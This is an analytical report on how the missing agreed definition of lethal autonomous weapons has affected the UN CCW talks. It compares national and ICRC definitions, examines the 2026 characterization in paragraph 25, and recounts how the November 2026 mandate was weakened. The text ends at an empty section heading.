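# The lack of an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons and its effect on efforts to regulate them

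## What is a lethal autonomous weapon, and who is trying to regulate it?

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

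For most of that time they had no common description of LAWS. They accepted one by consensus in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on 4 September 2026. It describes the weapons by what they can do, and states can still revise it. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called it "a working characterization", according to a United Nations transcript of the last day. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argued that it leaves key questions open. So "no agreed definition" now means that no binding or settled definition exists. The treaty's parties met again in November 2026 and extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

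### The steps of an attack

An attack has roughly four steps: detecting an object, identifying it, selecting it as the target, and engaging it, which usually means opening fire. A soldier with a rifle does all four, but a machine can take over any of them. The argument about autonomous weapons is largely about which steps the machine takes over and for how long.

One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies have mounted on warships since about 1980 as a last defence against incoming missiles. Its manufacturer says it "automatically detects, evaluates, tracks, engages and performs kill assessment" (quoted in Perrin, 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*). The radar picks up a moving object, and a computer compares its speed and course with stored criteria for a threat. If several objects meet the criteria, the computer ranks them and points the gun at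 one. The gun fires, and the radar shows whether the object is still coming.

A sailor could step in at any of these points. A crew member might watch the radar and decide whether a fast blip is a missile or a friendly jet. Or the machine might do everything up to the last step and wait for someone to press a button. In automatic mode nobody does either, because a missile at close range leaves only seconds to react. The crew still decides whether to switch the gun on and in which mode, and can switch it off.

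Perrin sets out the usual labels for the human role in operating a weapon. With a human "in the loop", the weapon can select targets and apply force only after a person authorises it. A human "on the loop" doesn't authorise the weapon's actions but supervises and can override them. With the human "out of the loop", nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes. Perrin counts a weapon as a LAWS if the human is either on or out of the loop. The labels describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself, since the same gun can be switched from one mode to another.

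The Harpy is an Israeli drone that destroys radar stations. Its operators don't need to know where a radar is beforehand. They send the drone to a designated area, where it searches for radar emissions and dives on the source. A person therefore chooses the area and the kind of target, and the machine finds the particular object it will destroy. Whether the person has selected the target depends on what "select" means, which is the subject of a working paper by Sari (2026).

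The number of such weapons in existence also depends on this choice of wording. Perrin lists the Phalanx and the Harpy as examples of LAWS, which would make the category more than forty years old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, describes LAWS as a special class of weapon not yet in widespread development. The two are almost certainly describing different sets of weapons. The facts about their use are also disputed. A UN panel of experts found that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone to attack militias autonomously, but the manufacturer contests the finding.

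### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

The Phalanx needs no AI in the modern sense, although popular accounts treat "autonomous weapon" and "AI weapon" as the same thing. Fixed rules about speed and direction are enough, because very little else in the sky behaves like an anti-ship missile. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that older defensive systems caused limited concern partly because their target profiles are simple and fixed, which gives an operator a good chance of understanding what might trigger them. The operator is also present and can adjust how the weapon functions or turn it off if the surroundings change.

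AI can also help with an attack while a person keeps the final decision. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives the example of a computer vision system that draws its operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. Armies also use decision-support systems, which go further by proposing or ranking targets for a person to approve. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the description of LAWS under discussion in Geneva would not cover such software, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The software may have found the target and recommended the strike, but a person approved it.

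The usual idea of an autonomous weapon includes a gun that follows a few fixed rules but excludes a powerful AI model that generates a list of human targets, even if the officer approving the list spends very little time on each name. For this reason, some participants want the talks to cover decision-support systems. SIPRI's researchers warned that adding them could reopen the question of what a LAWS is and send the group "back to square one".

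AI still matters to the debate because it affects what an autonomous weapon can attack. PAX points to more complex target recognition, swarms of cooperating weapons, and greater mobility. A weapon that can search for a certain type of vehicle in a town, and not only for a missile over open sea, will encounter many more objects that resemble its target, so its user will find it harder to foresee what it will hit.

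### Three phrases for the human role

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places its duties on states and individuals rather than machines. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take precautions, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These duties require judgement about a particular situation. If a weapon finds its target an hour after the last person touched it, it is unclear when anyone made that judgement and how much they needed to know, and states have answered these questions with competing phrases.

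The British advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. It used the word "meaningful" to exclude cases such as a person pressing a button whenever a light comes on. It argued that the person should understand the target and its surroundings, and should have the time and the means to stop the attack. Campaigners and many of the governments that want a treaty favour this wording or something near it, but no binding text defines it.

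In discussing the use of force, the United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "human control." The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. A commander can exercise judgment in advance, by planning the mission and deciding that the weapon suits the place, whereas control suggests directing the weapon while it operates. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum that applies in every case. The Congressional Research Service points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, the policy does not prohibit the development or use of LAWS.

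The compromise is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which takes one noun from each side. It appears in the rolling text, the successive drafts that In den Bosch circulated between 2024 and 2026. The November 2024 draft, which Perrin quotes, put "control" first. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that by September 2025 "judgement" came first and delegations were still debating what the whole phrase meant. Its purpose, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint, is to ensure that systems which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention comply with IHL.

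The choice of phrase makes little difference for a Phalanx on a warship in open water, because the crew knows what the gun will shoot at, can see the surroundings and can switch it off. The choice matters more for the Harpy. A commander who studied the area beforehand and concluded that it held only military radars has exercised judgement, and an American lawyer could well call the level appropriate. Someone who insists on meaningful human control would ask what the commander knows when the Harpy dives, since a radar may have moved next to a hospital by then. Both could argue that "context-appropriate" supports their position.

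Several governments want to leave the required form of human control undefined. In September 2026, Russia's delegation said that human control is an important element in complying with international humanitarian law (IHL), but that states should decide its specific forms and methods themselves, according to the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. A few days earlier, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to "control and human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On the other side, the peace group PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, held a side event during the same session about the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'", which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists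 on its page for the talks.

### How the CCW works

The main CCW treaty contains general provisions, while its restrictions are in protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, that states join separately. A rule on LAWS could become a sixth protocol. In 2022, eleven states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, submitted a "Draft Protocol VI", which is listed among the documents in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

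The CCW has 128 parties, which decide by consensus. A proposal passes without a vote if no party objects, so one government can block what the other 127 want. A new protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it, but a state that doesn't intend to join can still prevent the others from adopting it within the CCW.

The consensus rule applies at every stage, so an unwilling state has many chances to block progress. The parties need consensus to give the GGE a mandate, and the GGE needs it again to adopt a report. In 2022 the parties even chose the group's chair by a "silence procedure", in which a nomination stands unless somebody objects in writing. Routine steps also give states leverage. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that when the GGE opened its last session on 31 August 2026, Russia agreed to confirm the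 rules of procedure but said it would regard its agreement as void if non-governmental groups politicised the work or made accusations against states.

States can avoid the veto by going to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by a two-thirds majority. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on LAWS by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. But the resolution does not bind states, and SIPRI says any agreement would have limited effect without the large military powers. Many states may see the consensus rule as an advantage because it helps keep those powers in the negotiations.

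António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a prohibition since 2018 and in 2023 recommended that states conclude a binding instrument by 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also want binding rules. Among governments, Brazil, Ireland and Norway have led the push for negotiations, while the United States, Russia, India and Israel are among the main opponents. This list of governments, reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), comes from Lex International, which funds work on the issue and has its own position on it. Russia and the United States hold that existing law is sufficient.

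In 2023 the Netherlands began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover all kinds of military AI and invite companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. REAIM has no authority to make law, and its documents are not binding.

### The talks from 2013 to 2023

The CCW's parties took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the parties set up the GGE, which first met in November 2017. Although its name refers to experts, the group is open to every party to the treaty, and most of the people who speak in it are diplomats.

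Its first report established that IHL applies fully to all weapons, including any future LAWS. In 2018 the group drew up possible principles and four options for what to do next. States could negotiate a binding treaty, issue a political declaration, continue discussing how people and machines interact and how existing law applies, or decide that existing law was enough.

The parties endorsed the guiding principles in 2019, after the group had added one on human-machine interaction. The principles remain the main product of the early talks. Under them, humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, and states assess risks while designing and testing it. The principles do not define LAWS. In its 2019 report, the group noted only that a common understanding of the concepts and characteristics "could aid" further work. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in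 *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the lack of an agreed definition had hampered the discussions.

The group's round of talks that began in 2020 ended in April 2021 without a substantive report, and later that year the group again failed to agree on conclusions. Its short 2022 report contained only a few sentences of substance, mainly that a state bears responsibility for its wrongful acts, including any that involve these weapons. The options from 2018 were all still under discussion, from a binding instrument to no new measures at all. In 2023 the group made somewhat more progress, agreeing that states should limit the types of targets such weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations.

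Late that year the parties gave the GGE a new mandate for 2024 and beyond. It was to agree, again by consensus, on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The wording let governments with opposite aims work on the same text. Agreeing to work on "elements" did not commit anyone to negotiating a treaty, and the "instrument" could turn out to be a binding protocol, as Austria and Brazil hoped, or a political document that changes no one's legal duties. In den Bosch read the mandate aloud at the start of the final session in August 2026 and told delegates their task was "nothing less, but also nothing more".

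## How do the main definitions differ, and what did states accept in 2026?

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon use the verbs "select" and "engage", but they differ in how much the machine must do by itself to qualify. The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) define the term broadly enough to include weapons that navies have used for decades. Britain and China have at times defined it so narrowly that probably no existing weapon qualifies.

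### The American, Red Cross, British and Chinese definitions

The Pentagon has kept nearly the same definition since it issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the January 2023 wording: a weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 edition said "human operator". The 2023 edition dropped "human", but Sari points out that it still defines an operator as a person. The definition also covers a weapon that its crew can override, as long as the weapon can select and fire on targets by itself. Sari was still citing the 2023 edition in August 2026, two months after the order to revise the directive.

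The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that a pilot has locked onto a particular tank is semi-autonomous. The Pentagon wrote these categories for its own staff, to settle which weapons need senior officials' approval before development and fielding. A wide definition restricts the Pentagon little, because the directive doesn't forbid a weapon for being autonomous. Supervised guns that protect ships and bases from incoming fire don't even need the extra approval.

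The ICRC's definition focuses more on what the user knows. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes the longer version, which covers weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After launch, such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description such as the outline of a tank or the signal of a radar. The user may therefore not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC (2026) has since used a shorter wording that is close to the Pentagon's and that it says many states share.

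The ICRC can use a wide definition because it wants different rules for different weapons within the category. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and proposed restricting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A gun like the Phalanx could count as autonomous and still be lawful when it shoots at missiles.

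By contrast, Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight. It classed machines that followed programmed rules to a predictable result as automated. The ministry added that fully autonomous weapons, by this definition, did not exist and were unlikely in the near future. Britain could therefore say it did not intend to build them without giving anything up. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition differed from those of most other governments.

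The ministry later changed its language. Its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. But when another Lords committee asked for an operational definition in 2023, the government declined to adopt one. Officials had argued that a narrow definition could quickly become outdated and hinder international discussions. Britain was still willing to help draft rules for autonomous weapons, and Sari lists it among seven governments that submitted draft articles on them in Geneva that year.

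China's position paper of 2018 gave LAWS five basic characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Hardly any commander would want a weapon with all five traits, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. In 2022 China divided the field into unacceptable systems, which have all five, and acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous but stay under human control and can be suspended at any time. China could support a ban on the unacceptable kind and keep almost everything a military might build. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegation gave a less cynical reason for a narrow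 definition in August 2026, arguing that a wide one would include equipment such as devices for lighting up a battlefield, which might kill someone only in extreme circumstances.

How broadly a government or organization defines autonomous weapons is a poor guide to how strictly it wants to regulate them. The ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions cover nearly the same weapons, but only the ICRC wants new law for them.

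### What paragraph 25 covers

The text that the GGE accepted on 4 September 2026 is much closer to the American and Red Cross definitions than to the British or Chinese ones. Paragraph 25, as quoted in Sari's EJIL: Talk! article, characterizes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Three sub-paragraphs cover who chose the target, uses that don't kill anyone, and later changes to the text.

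The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had a simpler main sentence, which did not mention death and required a "functionally integrated" combination. Its sub-paragraph on targets provided only that a weapon still counted if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. States later excluded cases in which people have chosen the specific target. The final text is therefore narrower than the draft on lethality and target choice, but Sari thinks it may be wider on what belongs to the system.

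According to a UN transcript, In den Bosch read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded before it adopted the paragraph. He invited comments, and only Türkiye spoke. It did not dispute his explanation, but it called the characterization descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. In den Bosch's remarks are good evidence of what delegates thought they were accepting, though a future negotiator could argue that the text matters more.

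In den Bosch explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, so what a system was built for or mainly does is irrelevant. This reading settled a dispute from the first day of the session, when China proposed limiting the category to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". India had also wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". In den Bosch answered China with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved extremely effective against tanks. Ireland saw a test based on design as a loophole.

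A capability test creates a problem for states with automatic defences, because a naval gun that can find and shoot a target by itself meets the test even when its crew has switched it to manual. Czechia asked the group to avoid readings that would automatically include air and missile defence or the systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets. In den Bosch mentioned no exemption for such weapons when he read out the understandings, although the December draft would have allowed certain types to be excluded later.

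The phrase "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated" because delegations could not agree on what the older term meant. According to in den Bosch, the new words conveyed the same meaning in simpler language. Military doctrine usually counts equipment as part of a weapon system only if the weapon needs it to function. In Sari's example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not part of the weapon system because the battery can fire without it.

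Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. The combination may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which parts belong to the weapon. Sari adds that a literal reading of "capable of" might include a component merely because it could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review it as part of a weapon.

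That literal reading seems strained, because the combination as a whole has to identify, select and engage targets, and a sensor alone cannot. The problem of shifting networks is harder to dismiss. Delegations also accepted the phrase for different reasons. Britain preferred it because "functionally integrated" had no understood definition. Pakistan was willing to accept it on the understanding that it covered components spread across separate units. The United Arab Emirates thought the older wording was more precise.

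States argued longer over lethality. On 31 August, In den Bosch proposed that the definition require the weapon to engage its target "with lethal force", and the United States and South Korea supported him. Panama asked whether a weapon would fall outside the text if a civilian lost a limb but survived. Switzerland asked what exactly the wording was meant to exclude. In den Bosch acknowledged that he needed the wording to get consensus.

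Russia suggested referring to lethal consequences instead. In den Bosch objected that nobody knows the result until after a weapon has been used, and Pakistan said it would struggle to support wording about consequences. Yet the adopted phrase, "results in loss of life", is closer to Russia's suggestion than to "lethal force". On its own, the phrase could suggest that a weapon becomes a LAWS only once it has killed somebody, but In den Bosch explained that "capable of" means the weapon only needs to be able to kill. Under another sub-paragraph, a weapon still counts as a LAWS when a particular use only injures people or destroys objects. The phrase probably excludes little beyond devices that cannot kill, such as a jammer that only blocks radio signals.

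States accepted the characterization as part of a larger set of elements, but cut other parts of it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had urged states to keep the last four requirements, along with paragraph 25, which it called a "workable and principled definition".

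### When a person has chosen the target

Sari shows that selecting a target is, in military practice, a long process of elimination. Under NATO doctrine, staff collect candidate targets, check the intelligence behind them and ask whether each is a lawful military objective. They then rank the remaining targets and send a list to the units that will attack. Before attacking, a unit must confirm that the object it has found is the one on the list. An autonomous weapon usually takes over only the last few steps, by searching for something that matches a profile people have already written.

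This leaves two ways to read "select". If it includes the operator's choice of a category, such as enemy tanks, a person always does part of the selecting, and a strict reader could say that no weapon selects targets by itself. If it means only finding a particular tank, the machine does all the selecting. Sari therefore argues that a definition should focus more on how the operator and machine divide the work than on how it joins verbs such as "identify" and "select".

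Paragraph 25(a) partly does this. It includes a weapon in the category if people have given it only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, and excludes it if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

There is a legal reason to draw the line there. Attackers have a duty to verify that a target is lawful. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that they can do this in full before launch if they have picked the target themselves. If the weapon will find the target, part of the checking must wait until it has done so.

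In den Bosch's example of a specific group was a particular formation that the attackers themselves have identified. A weapon that makes its own choice from a class of targets still counts as a LAWS. Panama, Bangladesh and others had asked for "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each member. In den Bosch refused because the word "group" would then add nothing. On his wording, if an officer identified a column of ten tanks and let a drone decide which of them to hit, the drone would presumably not be a LAWS. It would be one if the officer sent it after any tank in the valley.

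The exclusion also raised the question of how much time could pass between a person choosing a target and the weapon striking it. A person might choose a convoy in the morning and the weapon might strike it in the evening, after civilians have joined it. Ireland warned that the operator's assessment degrades the longer a system operates, and Brazil wanted the text to take account of this. In den Bosch tried adding "and the moment of engagement", so that a weapon would be excluded only if people determined both the target and the timing.

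Türkiye objected that this would bring in loitering munitions, which circle in the air before they strike, and fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves after launch. Singapore pointed out that nobody launching an ordinary missile or torpedo at a moving target knows the exact moment of impact. Pakistan welcomed the addition because it wanted to cover weapons that operate over a long period and strike without a person choosing when. Britain proposed "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "the timing of the attack". In den Bosch left both under consideration at the end of the day, but he did not mention timing when he read out the understandings four days later.

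France pointed out that a weapon outside the characterization is still subject to international humanitarian law, so exclusion affects only whether any special rules would cover it.

### Four systems under five definitions

The table applies the definitions to four kinds of system. The British column uses the 2017 doctrine because the government has not adopted a formal definition to replace it. The Chinese column uses the five traits from 2018. The entries are interpretations of the wording, and some governments would dispute them.

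| System | United States | United Kingdom | China | ICRC | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic defence gun, such as the Phalanx | In: it selects and fires by itself, even under supervision | Out: it follows fixed rules | Out: the crew can switch it off | In: a match with a target profile triggers it | In: it can kill, and the chair named no exemption for defence |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition, such as the Harpy | In: it finds the individual radar | Out: it does not understand wider intent | Out: it does not learn or expand its abilities | In: the user may not know which radar it will hit | In if it hunts any radar in an area; unclear if sent against one known group |
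| Drone homing in on a target its operator has locked | Out: semi-autonomous | Out: it carries out a person's choice | Out: a person chose the target | Out: the user knows the specific target | Out, but unclear if the same drone can also find its own targets |
| Decision-support system | Out: it engages nothing | Out: it depends on a person's decision | Out: it carries no weapon | Out: it applies no force | Out while a person approves each strike; unclear if it also feeds an autonomous weapon |

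The American and Red Cross definitions classify every system in the table the same way. The British and Chinese definitions cover none of the listed systems, so a treaty based on either one would be easy to sign.

Classifications under paragraph 25 are the least certain, partly because it combines a test of what a machine can do with an exclusion that depends on what people did before a particular attack. Suppose an officer sends a Harpy into a wide area to attack any radar it finds. The officer has chosen only a class of targets, so the weapon counts as a LAWS. If the officer then sends an identical Harpy against three radars that scouts have just located in one air-defence battery, the officer has identified a specific group of targets, and the exclusion seems to apply. One government could classify the Harpy by its hardware and another by its mission, and both could cite paragraph 25.

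The same difficulty affects the drone locked onto a target. If it loses sight of the target behind a building and then picks out a similar vehicle on the other side, it has arguably selected a target itself. A drone that can do this might count as a LAWS under a definition based on capability, whatever its operator intended.

Decision-support software is easier to classify when a person reviews its output before a weapon is used. Sari describes Israel's Habsora, which reportedly cross-checks intelligence, such as whether a flagged telephone is at a given address, before it alerts an analyst. A GGE chair's paper of 2021 excluded weapons that are autonomous only in functions other than selecting and engaging targets, and Australia told the 2026 session that the text was not meant to capture software that only provides information to a LAWS. But if an army removed the analyst and connected such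 software directly to an armed drone, the two would be operating together and could jointly fit paragraph 25, even though neither does alone.

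## Did the missing definition stall the talks?

The missing definition slowed the talks, but it probably wasn't the reason states didn't negotiate a treaty. When states accepted a characterization in September 2026, the opponents of a treaty raised other objections, and in November the talks stalled over the word "negotiate".

People who follow the talks disagree about what caused the deadlock, and some see the missing definition as a real obstacle. A government that may have to give up or restrict weapons needs to know which ones, and it has good reason to hesitate if a ban might cover the guns on its own ships. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) lists the definition and human control as key areas of disagreement. The American delegation told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that a characterization had "long eluded us", partly because the technology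 was advancing so fast (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

Others suspect that some states use the debate over definitions as a delaying tactic. Openly opposing a treaty every year hurts a state politically, whereas asking for another round of talks on the meaning of "select" looks conscientious and also holds up a treaty. The missing definition may also have hardly mattered, because the CCW decides by consensus and a single government could have blocked a treaty however clear the wording was.

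These explanations imply different outcomes once a characterization exists. If the lack of a definition was the obstacle, agreeing on one should have allowed negotiations to begin. If governments were using the issue as a tactic, they should have found new reasons to wait. If the consensus rule was decisive, one state's refusal should have been enough to block negotiations, whatever its reason.

### The Geneva drafts from 2024 to 2026

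The GGE met for ten days in each of the three years. At the group's second session in 2024, In den Bosch introduced the rolling text, and campaigners' first reviews were poor. In *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, Varella (2024) said the GGE "couldn't be further away" from a meaningful outcome and blamed a minority of states.

A year later, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025). France and Germany joined, but Britain did not. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty, but the ICRC also counted more than 70.

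So about half of the treaty's parties were willing to negotiate before there was an agreed definition of LAWS, which is strong evidence that states can begin without one. Many of the 70 own no such weapons and have little reason to worry about how they are defined, but France and Germany do have reason to worry, because both have large arms industries.

In den Bosch circulated a draft of the final report in July 2026 and a revised one on 3 September, the day before the session ended. According to a United Nations transcript, he had removed one paragraph. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" in it because that is treaty language, and he feared that replacing it with "should" would weaken duties states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the paragraph's removal.

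He also softened a paragraph on how well people must understand these weapons. The earlier wording was meant to ensure that people understood them, and the new wording only that they could. Some delegations had complained that the paragraph contained terms with no agreed meaning in IHL. This dispute was also about definitions, but of the terms used to describe duties rather than of the weapon itself.

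The first reactions that day were friendly. South Korea and Canada could accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it a minimum and warned that further deletions would put the whole package at risk. Russia wanted "further fine-tuning". The United States thought the draft dealt well with prohibitions and regulations and gave the talks a sound basis. It was still concerned about whether the text stated the law accurately, which it described as "a technical exercise".

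The changes on the last day went well beyond fine-tuning. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed:

- language requiring the weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a provision on ethical considerations
- a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

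The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had been asked to leave. The two delegations each brought about ten legal experts, nearly double the number from many other countries. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the discussions, and neither government answered its questions. Austria's public account a week later is consistent with the story but names nobody. It mentions deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute.

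The adopted report still contains the characterization, the prohibitions that follow from existing law, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability. It requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, instead of requiring that the weapon be predictable and reliable. This is a weaker requirement because an operator may understand that a weapon behaves erratically. France listed other omissions, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Panama said the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

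Vague wording is an unlikely explanation for these cuts. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones. American officials had therefore worked with such requirements for years. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, and the new version was still unpublished in late September. The US government may have objected to accepting these requirements internationally, or it may have planned to loosen them at home.

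Deliberate delay doesn't explain this session especially well either. States that wanted a treaty, such as Ireland and Panama, argued over the characterization as stubbornly as China or India did. The United States later named the characterization as one of the group's two main advances. If the United States or Russia had wanted to use the definition to block the report, they could have withheld consensus on paragraph 25. They accepted that paragraph and cut the obligations instead.

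During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) told delegates that adopting anything weaker than the draft would undo years of progress. Days after the cuts, it still judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiations. Campaigners had reason to make the first statement to protect the draft and the second to maintain momentum.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia and the United States explained their positions at the preparatory meeting in September, a week after accepting the characterization. Russia argued that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no "convincing arguments" for extra restrictions or prohibitions, and thought LAWS could reduce the harm done in war. It supported a new mandate for the GGE, as long as the group remained "a forum for discussions".

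The United States was warmer in tone and did not rule out a treaty. It asked for more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It proposed a mandate of several years, more sessions per year, and subgroups on specific legal or technical issues. Neither delegation complained that these weapons still had no agreed definition.

Even a lawyer who favoured a treaty might ask the American questions, but states could have answered them during treaty negotiations. Austria argued that only work towards a concrete outcome, not another mandate merely to deliberate, would settle the outstanding issues. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye had already stated for the record, on the day the GGE adopted its report, that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

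On 22 October a coalition of 50 states led by Ireland called for a mandate to negotiate. It proposed 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027, ending with a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how an argument over the rights of observers disrupted the conference's first day, 16 November. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a similar Russian objection in November 2024. Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the parties had to meet informally. A state can evidently slow the talks without a dispute about definitions.

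The most detailed account of the following days comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but its wording then changed several times:

- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
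- On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
- During the night this became a plain "protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about two in the morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

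The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Under the final mandate, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but the mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News.

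The contested words in Løvold's account all concerned what states would be doing, what kind of document they would produce and whether it would contain prohibitions; none described the weapon. If the lack of a definition had been the main obstacle, at least some of the argument would probably have been about paragraph 25. That obstacle may have been only partly removed, since states can still revise the paragraph, but a more precise definition would not have met Russia's stated objection, which was to new restrictions as such.

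The consensus rule explains the outcome better than the missing definition does. The talks failed in much the same way in December 2021, when the parties had no characterization. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) named the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. Five years later the parties had a characterization but still could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

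Still, the rule can't be the whole explanation. In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons under the same procedure, because no major military power cared enough about the weapon to block it. States need a reason to use their veto, and with autonomous weapons that reason is probably military advantage, since the states that resist binding rules include several with the most advanced programmes.

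Russia also insists that the CCW is the best place for the subject and that discussion elsewhere is counterproductive. Critics plausibly see this as a wish to keep its veto. But South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the talks, because splitting them between forums could deepen divisions. South Korea shared that worry and stressed the need to involve all the major states.

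### The REAIM summits

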